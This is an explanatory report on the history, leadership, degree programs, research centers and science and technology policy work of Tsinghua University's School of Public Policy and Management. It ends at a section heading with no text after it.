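# Tsinghua University's School of Public Policy and Management: history, structure and work on science, technology and AI policy

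## How was the school founded, and who has led it?

The School of Public Policy and Management (SPPM) is a graduate school for the study of government, founded in 2000 by Tsinghua University in Beijing. It awards master's degrees and doctorates, runs short courses for serving officials, and houses research centers that advise Chinese government bodies. According to the school's *About SPPM*, it has over 60 faculty members and provides executive training for more than 80,000 officials from central ministries and local governments. Its Chinese name, 公共管理学院, translates as "school of public management" and does not include the word "policy".

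Tsinghua University dates from 1911. In 1952, three years after the founding of the People's Republic, the government reorganized higher education across the country and turned Tsinghua into a polytechnic that mainly trained engineers. Other universities absorbed its economics department. Tsinghua SEM's *Past Leadership*, a list of the heads of the School of Economics and Management and the departments before it, has a gap from 1952 to 1979. From 1978 Tsinghua gradually restored the sciences, economics and management, law and the humanities. The School of Public Policy and Management opened late in this rebuilding, when engineering was still at the center of the university.

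The school's English name joins two subjects that overlap a good deal. Public policy is the study of how governments choose what to do, such as whether to subsidize electric cars, and whether those choices work. Public administration is the study of how state bodies organize, staff and fund the work, including which local bureau should check the subsidy claims. In China, "public management" usually covers both. Tsinghua SPPM's *Message from the Dean* uses the term broadly to mean allocating public resources, making and carrying out policies, and providing public services.

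The professional degree in the field is the Master of Public Administration (MPA). In *穷究经世治国之学 造就21世纪领导者*, the campus reporter 黄 (2001) interviewed Xia Shuzhang, a scholar of administration who had campaigned for a Chinese MPA for twenty years. Xia said that MBA graduates work for the profit of a firm, while MPA graduates work for government agencies and the public. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree and at least four years' work in government or another public body. Xia also claimed that 10 to 20% of American federal civil servants held an MPA or a similar degree, as did 50 to 60% of those who worked on public policy, but gave no source for these figures.

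### The founding in 2000

Tsinghua had an institute studying public policy four years before it had the school. Tsinghua SPPM's *Institute for 21st Century Development, Tsinghua University* (2024) describes how the university set up the institute in 1996 to study development strategies and public policies for the coming century. There is little evidence that the school grew out of this institute, which had its own university-level status and still exists. SPPM now lists it among its affiliated centers and doesn't claim it as a predecessor.

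Tsinghua SPPM gives 2000 as its founding date but doesn't specify the month, the founding decision or the first dean. Baidu Baike's online encyclopedia entry *薛瀾* lists Xue Lan, who later became dean, as a professor at the school from October 2000. If that is right, the school existed by that autumn.

The MPA followed within months. Huang (黄) reported that at the end of 2000 the academic degrees office of the State Council (China's cabinet) approved a first group of universities to offer the degree on a trial basis. Tsinghua was one of them, and the school's MPA brochure from about 2017 lists the approval first among the program's milestones. Dong (董, 2003), writing in the same campus newspaper as Huang, put the number of pilot universities at 24. Part of the motive was China's approaching entry into the World Trade Organization. Huang's article presents the degree as a response to the strain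 that membership would put on the way Chinese officials managed things.

MPA teaching began in 2001. Tsinghua's first class included Peng Tao, who got the top mark in the first national entrance examination for the degree and later ran an office in the Ministry of Commerce. In the first national evaluation of MPA teaching, in 2006, Tsinghua tied for first place with the top grade throughout. By July 2017, according to Tsinghua SPPM, a little over 1,750 people had taken the degree there, around a hundred a year. Far more officials, tens of thousands, have attended the short courses.

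SPPM calls itself China's first graduate school of public policy. It earlier described itself as the first graduate school of public administration, a bolder claim because more schools compete for it. Some rivals were founded at about the same time. Northwest University School of Public Management, in Xi'an, dates its establishment to July 2000 and its university's work on the subject to the 1980s. Renmin University of China's *The 20th Anniversary for the Establishment of RUC School of Public Administration* (2021) describes a celebration held in October 2021, which puts the founding of the Beijing school in 2001. The school of public administration at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, in Wuhan, was almost three years old when 董 visited in December 2003, so it opened around the end of 2000 or the start of 2001.

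Tsinghua's school therefore opened before Renmin's and probably before Huazhong's. It may well have opened after Northwest's, which dates from July, because nothing places Tsinghua's opening earlier in the year than October. The claim is still consistent with these dates if "graduate" means that Tsinghua's was the first Chinese school of its kind to teach only graduates. Northwest offers eight undergraduate majors, and Huazhong's school already had three in 2001, while SPPM's own list of programs starts at the master's level. It is doubtful that Tsinghua's was the first Chinese school of public administration of any kind, and the claim would be wrong if taken to mean that Tsinghua introduced the subject to China.

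### The early years, and a missing name

Xue Lan became dean in 2008. According to Baidu Baike, Xue was associate dean from 2000 to 2002 and executive associate dean from 2002 to 2007. Unless the post was vacant, someone else was dean for the school's first seven or eight years, but the school's published history does not name that person.

Xue's second title, executive associate dean, is normally given in Chinese institutions to the deputy who handles daily business, often because the head has another job. For example, Zhu Rongji was dean of Tsinghua's School of Economics and Management from 1984 to 2001, according to the school's records, and was also premier of China for the last three of those years. SPPM may have begun under a similar arrangement, with a senior government figure as dean and Xue as manager, though the titles alone don't prove this.

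The school worked closely with the state from the start. *Harvard President at Tsinghua to Launch MPA Program*, by Li and Liu, describes the opening on May 12 of a course for 51 officials aged 34 to 49. The year was evidently 2002, since Harvard's president, Lawrence Summers, spoke there of the 23 years since a first visit in 1979. Despite the headline, this was a training course, not the MPA degree. SPPM ran it with Harvard's Kennedy School of Government and the Development Research Center of the State Council, the cabinet's policy research body. The officials studied theory and Chinese policy in Beijing, then moved to Harvard for a second phase. Summers told them that China's growth depended above all on "how wisely it is led by its public officials".

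The Ministry of Education and the Communist Party's Organization Department, which manages officials' careers, gave permission for that course. The two-year-old school could not have filled a classroom with administrators from central and local government on its own authority.

In 2003 SPPM was among the first schools to obtain "Level-1" authorization in public administration, according to *School of Public Policy and Management*, a member profile from the International Public Policy Association (IPPA). China sorts academic subjects into broad first-level disciplines and narrower branches, and this authorization covers the broad discipline. The profile shares whole phrases with the school's own publicity, so it is hardly an independent source.

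### Xue Lan, dean from 2008 to 2018

Xue was born in Beijing in 1959 and went to the United States in 1985 for a master's degree in the management of technological systems and public administration at the State University of New York at Stony Brook. Xue received a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University in 1991. According to the official biography, Schwarzman College's *薛 澜*, Xue was then an assistant professor at George Washington University before returning to China and joining Tsinghua in 1996. Xue's research field was science and innovation policy, a close match for an engineering university that wanted to teach government.

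Xue was also one of many scholars who returned from abroad. In 1996 China's central leaders received a group of people who had studied overseas, and Tsinghua SPPM names four who later joined its faculty: Xue, Hu Angang, Yang Yansui and Cui Zhiyuan. Xue lectured to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, at collective study sessions in 2003 and 2011. The first lecture came five years before Xue became dean, which suggests that Xue's access to the leadership did not depend on the title.

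In July 2013, during Xue's deanship, the school's MPA became the first outside the United States to be accredited by NASPAA, the US-based association of public affairs schools. According to IPPA's profile, SPPM ranked first in both research and academic reputation, and second overall, in the national appraisal of disciplines reported that year. The MPA brochure mentions the two first places but describes the overall result only as near the top. Under Xue, the school also expanded its English-language teaching for international students.

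Jiang XiaoJuan succeeded Xue as dean in 2018. According to Tsinghua SPPM's *Professer Jiang XiaoJuan was appointed Dean of the School of Public Policy* (2018), Tsinghua's university affairs meeting discussed and approved the appointment. On November 15, the head of the organization department of the university's Party committee read out the decision to more than 200 professors and students in the school's lecture hall. The university's president, Qiu Yong, then explained the choice and praised Xue's two decades of work. The account mentions no search or faculty vote. This suggests that the university appoints its deans with the involvement of the Party's personnel office.

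According to Baidu Baike, Xue became dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua's college for an international master's program, in September, two months before the ceremony. Xue also chaired SPPM's academic committee from 2019.

### Jiang Xiaojuan, dean from 2018

Unlike Xue, who had made a career in universities, Jiang Xiaojuan came from the center of government. After a year as a visiting scholar in New Zealand, Jiang earned a doctorate in economics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in 1989 and later headed the academy's institute of finance and trade economics. Jiang then served at the State Council, China's cabinet, from 2004 to 2018, according to the biography at the China Development Research Foundation. Jiang's posts there included deputy director of the research office and deputy secretary-general, a job near the top of the cabinet's administrative staff.

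Qiu said at the ceremony that Jiang was appointed partly because of familiarity with how public policies are made. While dean, Jiang also sat on the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and was vice-chair of its committee on social affairs.

Tsinghua SPPM's *News* reports two events that followed within weeks. On January 8, 2019, the Chinese Public Administration Society, the field's national association, elected Jiang as its head at a congress attended by the secretary-general of the State Council. On January 16, Tsinghua and the China Association for Science and Technology, the national body for scientists' organizations, opened a joint center on the governance of science and technology. Planning for the center must have begun before Jiang arrived, so its opening is weak evidence of a new direction. The election is better evidence of what Jiang brought,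 because it made the school's dean the leader of the whole profession, with the cabinet's support.

The school's outside advisers had similar rank. Tsinghua SPPM (2020) reports that the members at its Global Advisory Board meeting that November included Ding Zhongli, a vice-chairman of the legislature's standing committee; Zhou Xiaochuan, the former central bank governor; and Wan Gang, then president of the science association that had co-founded the new center.

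### Zhu Xufeng, the current dean

Jiang was still dean in April 2019, when a delegation from the French university Sciences Po visited. Zhu Xufeng had taken over by May 17, 2024, when Tsinghua SPPM's *Meet the Deans* (2024) announced a promotional film in which Zhu appears as dean.

Zhu rose through Tsinghua. Tsinghua University's *Zhu Xufeng* lists a bachelor's degree in environmental engineering in 2000, the year SPPM opened, and a doctorate in public management in 2005. Zhu then became a professor at Nankai University in Tianjin and returned to Tsinghua in 2012. An older biography, Tsinghua University's *ZHU Xufeng*, lists Zhu as associate dean of the school, so the appointment as dean was an internal promotion, as Xue's had been. Zhu and Xue had worked together since at least 2007, when they published an article on Chinese think tanks.

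The school advises the government, and its dean, Zhu, studies how such advice works. Zhu specializes in think tanks, with books that include *The Rise of Think Tanks in China* (2013) and *The Politics of Expertise in China* (2019). Zhu also directs the science and technology governance center that opened in 2019 and sits on a United Nations committee on development policy.

Changes under Zhu are harder to identify than those under Xue, partly because Zhu's start date is uncertain. The 2024 film emphasizes the school's international side, with 30% of students coming from abroad and over 140 countries represented. The president of Sciences Po joined the Global Advisory Board for its November 2025 meeting, held in the school's 25th year (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua SPPM holds 2025 Global Advisory Board Meeting*). Qiu Yong, the university's former president and then secretary of its Party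 committee, again gave the welcome.

### The dean and the Party secretary

Qiu's move from one office to the other reflects the two lines of authority in Chinese universities, one administrative and one belonging to the Communist Party. Each school within a university has the same pairing. In June 2026 Tsinghua SPPM's *Management Team* listed Xie Jin, the Party secretary, ahead of Zhu, the dean. Below them were five deputies, divided between associate Party secretaries and associate deans, and two assistant deans. The Party secretary can also be an academic at the school. Tsinghua University's *Board of Directors*, a list for its institute on sustainable development, identifies an earlier secretary, Peng Zongchao, as a professor of the school as well.

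SPPM does not publish how its Party secretary and dean divide their duties, but schools at other universities do, and their lists are similar. Central South University's *Leadership Team* lists the life sciences school's secretary as responsible for the Party committee's work and the dean for administration and finances. Sun Yat-sen University's *Leadership* is more detailed about its business school, where the secretary oversees Party organization, matters concerning officials, the political education of staff, discipline, security and confidentiality, and publicity. The secretary also oversees the school's academic journals and "the construction of an independent knowledge system", a phrase for the effort to build social science on Chinese concepts instead of imported ones.

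If SPPM follows the same pattern, Zhu is responsible for the school's budget and daily operations, and Xie for Party personnel matters and political education. The two roles are not clearly separated. At Sun Yat-sen, the secretary is also responsible for journals and the concepts that scholars use, which are academic matters by most definitions.

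## What does the school teach, and how is its research organized?

Tsinghua SPPM lists nine degree programs, three in Chinese and six in English. The Chinese programs are the MPA, a more academic Master of Management and a doctorate. The English ones are all master's degrees, which the school launched between 2007 and 2020.

| Program | Students | Length | Fees and funding | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
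| Master of Management | New graduates and others who pass the national exam | Probably 2 years | 8,000 yuan a year | 668 trained by end of 2016 |
| MPA | Working officials and managers | 2.5–4 years | 138,000 yuan part-time, 59,000 full-time | 190 places in 2017 |
| PhD | Future researchers | – | – | 176 trained by end of 2016 |
| MPA in International Development (MID), 2007 | Future development professionals | 2 years | 120,000 yuan around 2014, with some scholarships | 180 students by about 2014 |
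| International MPA (IMPA), 2008 | Officials of division-head rank or above, under 45 | 1 year | China's Ministry of Commerce pays | Up to 15 in 2026 |
| MPA in International Development and Governance (MIDG), 2015 | Mid- to senior-level officials and managers from developing countries | 2 years | Ministry of Commerce pays | Up to 15 in 2026 |
| Public Policy for Sustainable Development Goals (MPP-SDG), 2018 | Graduates who want to work on sustainable development | 3 years, partly in Geneva | 120,000 yuan for foreign students, plus Geneva's fees | – |
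| IMPA in the Belt and Road Initiative (IMPA-BRI), 2018 | Preferably senior officials and managers, under 45 | 1 year | Tanoto Foundation China paid in 2025–26 | – |
| IMPA for Future Leaders, 2020 | People whom the China Foundation for Peace and Development recommends | 1 year | The same foundation pays | – |

Tsinghua's graduate admissions office now also lists a dual degree with City University of Hong Kong, which combines the MPA with an executive MBA. The program had 15 places in 2022, according to Tsinghua University and City University of Hong Kong's *清华大学－香港城市大学MPA-EMBA双硕士学位项目2022年招生简章* (2021).

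### The MPA and the short courses

The MPA is by far the largest degree. By the end of 2016 the school had trained just under 4,000 degree students, including 2,645 in the MPA and 508 in the international programs, according to Tsinghua SPPM's Chinese brochure for the Geneva degree. The MPA figure is about 900 higher than the number who had received the degree by mid-2017, so it presumably includes students who had not finished. The school planned to admit 190 more MPA students in 2017 (Tsinghua SPPM, *清华大学2017年公共管理硕士（MPA双证）研究生招生简章*).

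Some MPA students apply on their own, while others are promising staff whom central ministries or the Party's provincial organization departments recommend. Tsinghua SPPM described both routes in its brochure of about 2017, which also invited applications from social organizations, large enterprises and the armed forces. Students could take the courses in four blocks of five or six weeks, one each semester, or on evenings and weekends. One student from the 2006 intake had run a county for ten years before enrolling, and recalled analyzing its problems with little more than experience and bits of self-taught knowledge.

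MPA applicants with a bachelor's degree now need three years' work experience, one year less than in 2001. The part-time MPA costs 138,000 yuan in total, about a third as much as Tsinghua's part-time MBA, according to the university's *清华大学2026年硕士研究生招生简章*. Tsinghua also has a full-time MPA track for Xinjiang, under a national scheme to train ethnic-minority personnel. Its other master's places under that scheme are all in engineering.

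The short courses for officials reach far more people than the degrees. The school counts over 80,000 officials in these courses, which is ten times the number of degree students even if that number has doubled since 2016. The two figures aren't really comparable, though, because the school doesn't say how long a course must last to count, or whether it counts someone who attends twice as two people.

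### Why foreign officials study there for free

The school started IMPA in 2008 after the Ministry of Education and the Ministry of Commerce, which then ran much of China's foreign aid, commissioned it to train senior administrators from developing countries. IMPA and MIDG are best understood as part of that aid. Tsinghua University's *International Master of Public Administration Admission Brochure* (2026) calls the students' home countries "recipient countries" and credits the commerce ministry's programs with strengthening "economic ties and friendship" between them and China, but gives no evidence that they did.

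The Ministry of Commerce pays for tuition, housing, flights and insurance, and gives each student 3,000 yuan a month. Students may not bring a spouse or children to live with them. MIDG students must pass a yearly evaluation to keep the scholarship, which ends after two years even if the degree is unfinished (Tsinghua University's *Master of Public Administration in International Development and Governance Program Admission Brochure* (2026)). Foreign governments help with recruitment. In March 2026 both brochures were on the website of the civil service office of Kiribati, a Pacific island state.

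IMPA students need at least 25 credits. Five are for Chinese language, history and culture, and three are for field study, with visits to places such as villages and development zones, so about a third of the degree is about China. The core courses cover public organizations, policy analysis and research design, and would be familiar to a student at an American policy school. The electives include a Schwarzman College course on the ethics and governance of AI.

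Through these programs, China gets a group of foreign officials each year who have studied its development at first hand and know people in Beijing. Each program has only 15 places, but the students already have some seniority when they arrive.

IMPA-BRI takes the same approach to countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, Xi Jinping's program of infrastructure and trade links. Its hosts for 2025–26 were the Tanoto Foundation's China branch, which paid for everything, and a center of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body. Applicants needed five years' full-time work experience, according to Tsinghua University's *IMPA-BRI Program Application Guide* (2025). Tsinghua SPPM's *About IMPA-BRI* (2026) names no host or sponsor, so the program's present funding is uncertain. The Future Leaders program, also an offshoot of IMPA, recruits people recommended by the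 China Foundation for Peace and Development, according to Tsinghua SPPM's *IMPA-FL*. The foundation therefore has a large say in who attends the program it funds.

MID and MPP-SDG are closer to ordinary international degrees. The school prefers MID applicants with experience in development but does not require it, and the program's first 180 students came from 45 countries (Tsinghua SPPM's *About the Program*). In 2009 MID joined a worldwide group of development degrees led by the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity. MIDG began in 2015 as an affiliate of MID for people already working in development.

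MPP-SDG is a dual degree with the University of Geneva. The two universities' presidents signed the agreement in January 2017, on the day Xi and the Swiss president witnessed the signing of a wider memorandum between the universities. In English, Tsinghua SPPM's *Program overview* (2021) presents the degree as preparation for work on sustainable development projects. The Chinese brochure adds the aim of sending more graduates to the United Nations and similar bodies and so increasing China's influence in international affairs.

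### Was the MPA's accreditation a first?

In 2013, the school's MPA became the first outside the United States to win NASPAA accreditation. Tsinghua SPPM's *SPPM's MPA Program Becomes First Outside the U.S. to Receive NASPAA Accreditation* (2013) relays NASPAA's announcement, and Inside Higher Ed also reported that the network had never before accredited a school outside the country. But good schools in other countries had operated without accreditation from the American association.

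A program seeking NASPAA accreditation first evaluates itself. A commission reviews this self-study, and a team spends two or three days on campus. Zhejiang University's *ZJU MPA Program earns NASPAA accreditation* (2019) describes these steps and reports that Zhejiang's program was accredited for seven years. If Tsinghua's first term was equally long, it ended in 2020, but the MPA did not pass its second review until August 2022. The pandemic may have caused the delay by making campus visits difficult.

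In March 2026 Tsinghua SPPM still described its MPA as the only program in China with a second NASPAA accreditation, which may be out of date. *Shanghai University of Finance and Economics attains global accreditation* (Cao, 2018) reported that both that university and Renmin University had the accreditation by July 2018, so seven-year terms there would have come up for renewal by 2025. The admissions office makes the safer claim that Tsinghua's MPA was the first in China to be reaccredited.

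Chinese evaluators have also rated the degree highly. In 2018 it got an A+, the grade for the top 2%, in the first national assessment of professional degrees. In 2025 it was among the first to receive a new Chinese accreditation for MPA programs.

### Four institutes and 37 centers

The school divides its full-time faculty of just over 60 among four in-house institutes. Tsinghua SPPM's *Long-standing In-House Research Centers* lists their subjects as international development and global governance, social organization and social governance, government management and innovation, and politics and policy. Tsinghua SPPM's *Institute of Politics and Policy* (2024) lists 14 topics for the last institute alone, including fiscal policy, rural governance, science and technology policy, and the governance of AI.

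The research centers are separate from the institutes and far more numerous. Tsinghua SPPM lists 24 university-affiliated centers, one of them twice. They study subjects such as rural China, Taiwan, philanthropy, crisis management and anti-corruption work. Several deal with science policy, including the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy (CISTP). The list also includes the Center for AI Governance. Two of the centers are joint institutes with companies, one of which is the state-owned China Electronics Corporation.

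The Institute for 21st Century Development is also on that list. According to the Chinese brochure for the Geneva degree, Tsinghua built the school on this institute and a department of public administration in October 2000. This is much better evidence that the school grew out of the institute than anything in the school's English-language history.

Tsinghua SPPM lists another 13 centers that belong to the school alone. Most cover narrower subjects, such as urban renewal, digital philanthropy and Taiwanese-funded companies.

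A center's status mainly shows who authorized it. SPPM can set up a school-affiliated center on its own. A university-affiliated center usually has Tsinghua's name in its title and presumably needs the university's approval. It is less clear how much control the university has afterwards, because neither list gives budgets, staff numbers or the rules for choosing a director.

A center's status probably matters less for staffing. The school recruits professors to Tsinghua University posts, according to its February 2026 job notice, so their jobs do not depend on a center. The school has 37 centers and a little over 60 faculty, which is fewer than two full-time professors per center. Adjuncts and postdoctoral fellows may fill some of the gap, but many centers must be small or share people, and the dean, Zhu Xufeng, directs at least two.

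One of these is the Think Tank Research Center, a school-affiliated center that SPPM set up on April 12, 2018. Tsinghua SPPM's *Think Tank Research Center* (2024) traces the decision to Xi's directives on "new-type think tanks" and to a joint opinion from the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council. Professor Su Jun chairs the board, and Xue Lan and Hu Angang are special advisers. The center plans to build a national database of think tanks and their experts, publish evaluations of think tanks in China and abroad, and form a network of organizations that do similar evaluations. The school does not disclose who pays for this.

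SPPM wants to build what it calls a world-class "think-tank cluster", and its own dean directs the center that evaluates think tanks. The center therefore has more reason to favor the school than an outside evaluator would.

### Who pays for the research, and what it may cost

The best figures on research money are old, covering the period from the school's founding to the end of 2011. In that time, Tsinghua SPPM carried out nearly 1,000 projects worth 224 million yuan, or about 20 million yuan a year. National ministries commissioned more than 200 of them, and local governments, companies and other institutions commissioned more than 500. Fewer than 100 came from the national science and social science funds and the Ministry of Education's research programs. These clients therefore commissioned at least seven in ten projects, but their share of the money could be lower, since a major academic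 grant may be worth many small commissions.

Most of the writing was for Chinese readers. By then, the school's staff had published over 1,700 articles, just over 60 of them in journals covered by the main international indexes. They also wrote policy reports. Hu Angang founded a series on China's national conditions, which the school describes as an important reference for central decision-makers.

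By about 2017, more than 80% of the faculty were leading consulting projects for national or local government. SPPM has also founded centers with central agencies in fields including development planning, rural studies, philanthropy and crisis management. Yang Weimin directed the school's center for planning research while serving as deputy head of the office of the Party's leading group on finance and economics, which prepares economic policy for the top leadership. A deputy head of the state planning commission was a part-time professor at the school.

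These arrangements give scholars access that few outsiders could get. For example, Xue and Hu both sat on the expert committee for China's 13th five-year plan. A ministry that helps found a center can also tell researchers which questions it needs answered, and may act on the results.

Government commissions probably bias what the researchers choose to study and publish. A professor who hopes for another commission has a reason to pick subjects that the ministry cares about, and to put the harshest criticism in a private report or leave it out. Colleagues are poorly placed to correct this because four in five of them also have government clients. None of this proves that a ministry has ever changed a finding. The school has had hundreds of clients, and the university employs its professors, so one angry ministry could not easily ruin a career. They have much less protection against the state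 as a whole, which also runs the university.

Foreign clients accounted for only a small share of the projects, just over 30 up to 2011. They included the United Nations, the World Bank, the Ford Foundation and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Brookings and the school also had a joint center in Beijing, the Brookings-Tsinghua Center for Public Policy, which opened in 2006 but no longer appears in the school's lists of centers.

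## How did science and technology policy become a major strand?

Science and technology policy is the study and design of how governments fund, steer and regulate research, innovation and new technologies. Researchers in this field might study whether a tax break makes companies do more research, or why so few university inventions go into production. Tsinghua set up a center for the subject at SPPM in 2003, the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy (CISTP). Three more centers had opened by 2019.

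### The national innovation system

CISTP also studies globalization and higher education, but the idea of a national innovation system best explains its work. Such a system consists of the firms, universities, laboratories and government agencies whose links shape innovation in a country. Researchers who use the idea study what moves between these organizations, such as money, trained people and know-how. A country can spend heavily on research and gain little if the results don't reach its manufacturers.

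China's spending on research and development rose from 0.6% of GDP in 1995 to 1.34% in 2005. Yet the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, concluded that China had yet to see the benefits, as Chen reported for the news site SciDev.Net in August 2007. *Measuring China's Innovation System* (Schaaper, 2009), a statistical study for the OECD, found that companies did more research than universities or government institutes but made too little use of those institutions' knowledge. Most of the country's research was experimental development, the late stage in which engineers turn existing knowledge into products. Many of its high-technology exports were assembled in Chinese factories from imported parts.

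The right advice depends on which links are weak. Many OECD countries had tried for years to interest their universities in practical research. China had the opposite problem, according to *OECD report on innovation in China*, a summary by ACA, a European association for academic cooperation. Its universities were so close to business that the OECD wanted some of them to step back and concentrate on science. Copying the usual Western policy would probably have made things worse.

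The idea of a national innovation system was already official when CISTP opened. The DRC (2007), the State Council's policy research body, dated the proposal to build one to 1998. The legislature added this goal to Article 2 of the Science and Technology Progress Law when it revised the law in December 2007. CISTP's specialty was therefore a concept that the government had adopted and needed people to work out in detail.

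### Four centers and their sponsors

Tsinghua set up each of the four centers with a national body behind it.

| Center | Opened | National partner | Head | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISTP | 2003 | Ministry of Science and Technology | Xue Lan | Research and advice on science and technology strategy |
| Center for Science, Technology, and Education Policy (CSTEP) | April 2006 | Ministry of Education | Su Jun | Training policy researchers and advising central and local government |
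| Institute for Chinese Development Strategy of Engineering & Technology | April 2011 | Chinese Academy of Engineering | Zeng Rong | Strategic studies of engineering for the academy and the state |
| Center for Science & Technology Development and Governance | January 2019 | China Association for Science and Technology | Zhu Xufeng | Research and advice on governing science, including its ethics and risks |

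CISTP has just over ten dedicated researchers and more than 40 research fellows, according to Tsinghua University (2024). It works with foreign centers in the same field, including Harvard's Belfer Center and the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex.

Tsinghua University's *Center for Science, Technology, and Education Policy* (2024) describes CSTEP as one of the Ministry of Education's "soft science" bases. In a 2007 survey form, the Ministry of Science and Technology defined soft science as research that combines natural science, social science and engineering to give official decisions a scientific basis. CSTEP's research includes the statistical study of policy documents and the governance of an "intelligent society".

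The engineering institute has the weakest tie to the school. It comes under the university's research office, and its head, Zeng Rong, is a vice president of Tsinghua. SPPM only "supports" it. Over a thousand academicians and experts have taken part in its projects, on subjects such as urbanization, energy and emerging industries, according to Tsinghua University's *Institute for Chinese Development Strategy of Engineering & Technology* (2024). The institute describes its model as a "small entity" with a "large alliance", so most of these people presumably work elsewhere.

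The older centers mainly study how China can innovate more, while the 2019 center also studies the harm that new technology may do. Tsinghua University's *Center for Science & Technology Development and Governance* (2024) lists bioethics, digital ethics and public participation among the center's topics, and the center issued a framework on AI in 2024. It works with Tsinghua's schools of life sciences and social sciences. At the opening, Xu Nanping, a vice minister of science and technology, called technology a double-edged sword, according to Tsinghua University's *Inaugural Ceremony Held for Center for Science and Technology Development and Governance* (2019). The center also aims to promote China's views on how the world should govern science.

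The four centers share a small group of leaders, so the strand has fewer people than four separate centers would suggest. Su Jun is also deputy director of CISTP, according to Tsinghua University's *SU Jun*. Columbia Global Centers' *Lan Xue* lists Xue as deputy director of what appears to be the engineering institute, under a slightly different English name.

### From a ministry's request to an OECD report

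CISTP names three major pieces of science policy that it worked on: the national medium- and long-term science plan, the revision of the Science and Technology Progress Law, and a joint study with the OECD of Chinese innovation policy. The OECD study is the easiest to follow from commission to outcome.

The Ministry of Science and Technology, which had backed CISTP's founding, asked the OECD for the review and ran it jointly with OECD staff. The work included workshops in Paris in September 2006 and in Chongqing that October, according to Instrument Business Outlook's *OECD Releases China Innovation Review*. In August 2007 the partners held a conference in Beijing, where the OECD released a preliminary report. The final version, OECD (2008), took account of the discussion there.

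*Chinese innovation ‘too isolated’*, published on September 11, 2008, reported that the OECD found China spent as much on research as Germany but innovated less than OECD countries with similar budgets. The OECD recommended that China reduce regional differences, get companies more involved, strengthen patent protection, increase cooperation between government and business, and make its markets more competitive.

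It is unclear how much of this came from Tsinghua. CISTP describes its part only as a "collaborative study". A Chinese journal's version of the review, *中国创新政策述评(I)* (2009), lists the OECD and the ministry as authors, but no university. The OECD's summary mentions the ministry but not the school. Official reports often leave out the academics who wrote background papers, so CISTP may well have done substantial work, but these outside sources do not link any finding or recommendation to it.

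The effect on Chinese policy is also uncertain. The revised science law required a national strategy on intellectual property, according to *National IP Strategy Listed into the New Scientific and Technological Progress Law*, a notice from China's patent office, CNIPA. That requirement sounds like the OECD's advice on patents. However, legislators met to discuss the draft law on August 26, 2007, according to China Daily's *Legislators deliberate changes to science law* (2007). The OECD released its preliminary findings the next day, so the published review can't have shaped the draft they were reading. Officials might still have picked up the ideas earlier, since the ministry had been working with the OECD for about a year.

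CISTP's role in the law is even harder to check, because the legislature revised the law in 2007 and again in December 2021, and CISTP does not specify which revision it worked on.

### The science plan

The evidence of the school's involvement is somewhat better for the science plan, which covered 2006 to 2020. Su Jun, a professor at the school, received an award in 2004 for a "major contribution" to the strategic research behind the plan, though Tsinghua's profile of Su doesn't specify who gave the award or what the contribution was.

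Su was one of many contributors. The science minister, Xu Guanhua, reported in April 2005 that more than 2,000 experts from science and industry had spent over a year on the research. Premier Wen Jiabao and other State Council leaders heard the results in seven half-day sessions, and officials then began drafting the plan.

China launched its 15-year science and technology plan in January 2006. The plan aimed to make China an "innovation-oriented society" by 2020 and a world leader in science and technology by 2050, according to Cao, Suttmeier and Simon (2006) in *China's 15-year science and technology plan*. It also set a target of spending at least 2.5% of GDP on research by 2020. In *China's Fifteen-Year Plan for Science and Technology*, a critical assessment for a Swedish government institute, Schwaag Serger and Breidne also saw the plan as motivated by the hope that technology would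 solve China's growing social and environmental problems.

Outsiders could not easily tell which of these goals Tsinghua had influenced. Xiao, Xu and Naughton (2022), in *The Chinese Science and Technology Planning Sub-System*, point out that outsiders know little about how Chinese planning works in practice. An article by chinapolicy gives a rough indication of the university's influence. It covers the research questions that the state planning body handed out for a five-year plan. Tsinghua took four of roughly 70, a good share for one university and the same number as Zhejiang University.

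In lecture slides, Xue (2021) gave a mixed verdict on the system that these policies helped to build. The slides listed the rapid growth of papers, patents and university places as gains. Under "regrets", they listed the gap with world leaders in critical technologies such as computer chips, the lack of strong brands and the economy's low overall productivity.

### Two lectures to the Politburo

Xue lectured to the Politburo at its collective study sessions, where experts or officials brief the Party's leaders on a chosen subject. Hu Jintao, then the Party's general secretary, made the sessions a standing practice in December 2002, according to the newspaper 郑州晚报 (2014).

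Xue spoke at the fourth session, in 2003, with the physicist Wang Enge and Zeng Guang, chief expert at China's disease control center. They covered world trends in science and technology, China's progress, and how technology could help against SARS, the epidemic China was then fighting (Tsinghua University, 2011). In 2011, Xue and Feng Fei, an industry specialist from the State Council's research center, lectured on strategic emerging industries, new industries that the government wanted to develop. The Politburo then discussed new energy and how China could innovate by its own efforts (Tsinghua University, 2011).

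Lecturers do not normally choose the subject. 郑州晚报 (2010), which interviewed past speakers, found that either the top leaders name it or staff in the Central Committee's general office pick it from current issues and submit it for approval. An invitation is therefore good evidence that the leaders were interested in Xue's field and trusted Xue to explain it, but weaker evidence that Xue put the subject on their agenda.

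The National Development and Reform Commission, which organized the 2011 session, also helped with the content. It gave Xue's team "plenty of materials" and guidance, and the team met officials several times while preparing. In the same account, Xue maintained that the school's advice rests on objective analysis and need not match the government's current views. That may be true of the school's private reports, but the lecture is weak evidence for it because the team prepared it so closely with a government agency.

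### How much does the 2018 ranking show?

In 2018 the Global Think Tank Research Center at Zhejiang University of Technology ranked CISTP 21st among China's university think tanks and first among those working on science and technology. CISTP publicizes the result without explaining the method, so it is unclear whether the ranking measured research quality, media attention or influence on officials. CISTP also does not say how many science and technology think tanks were ranked.

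Other rankings use different methods and get different results. The 2022 edition of the ranking by 浙江大学 (Zhejiang University) covered 403 think tanks worldwide, and its measures included news activity and publications per person. Its top ten Chinese university think tanks included a Tsinghua institute on China's national conditions, but not CISTP. Tsinghua's own think tank report, 清华大学 (2018), used big data, including social media. CISTP's first place is consistent with a strong reputation in its field, but does not show that ministries follow its advice.

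### Why did the strand grow?

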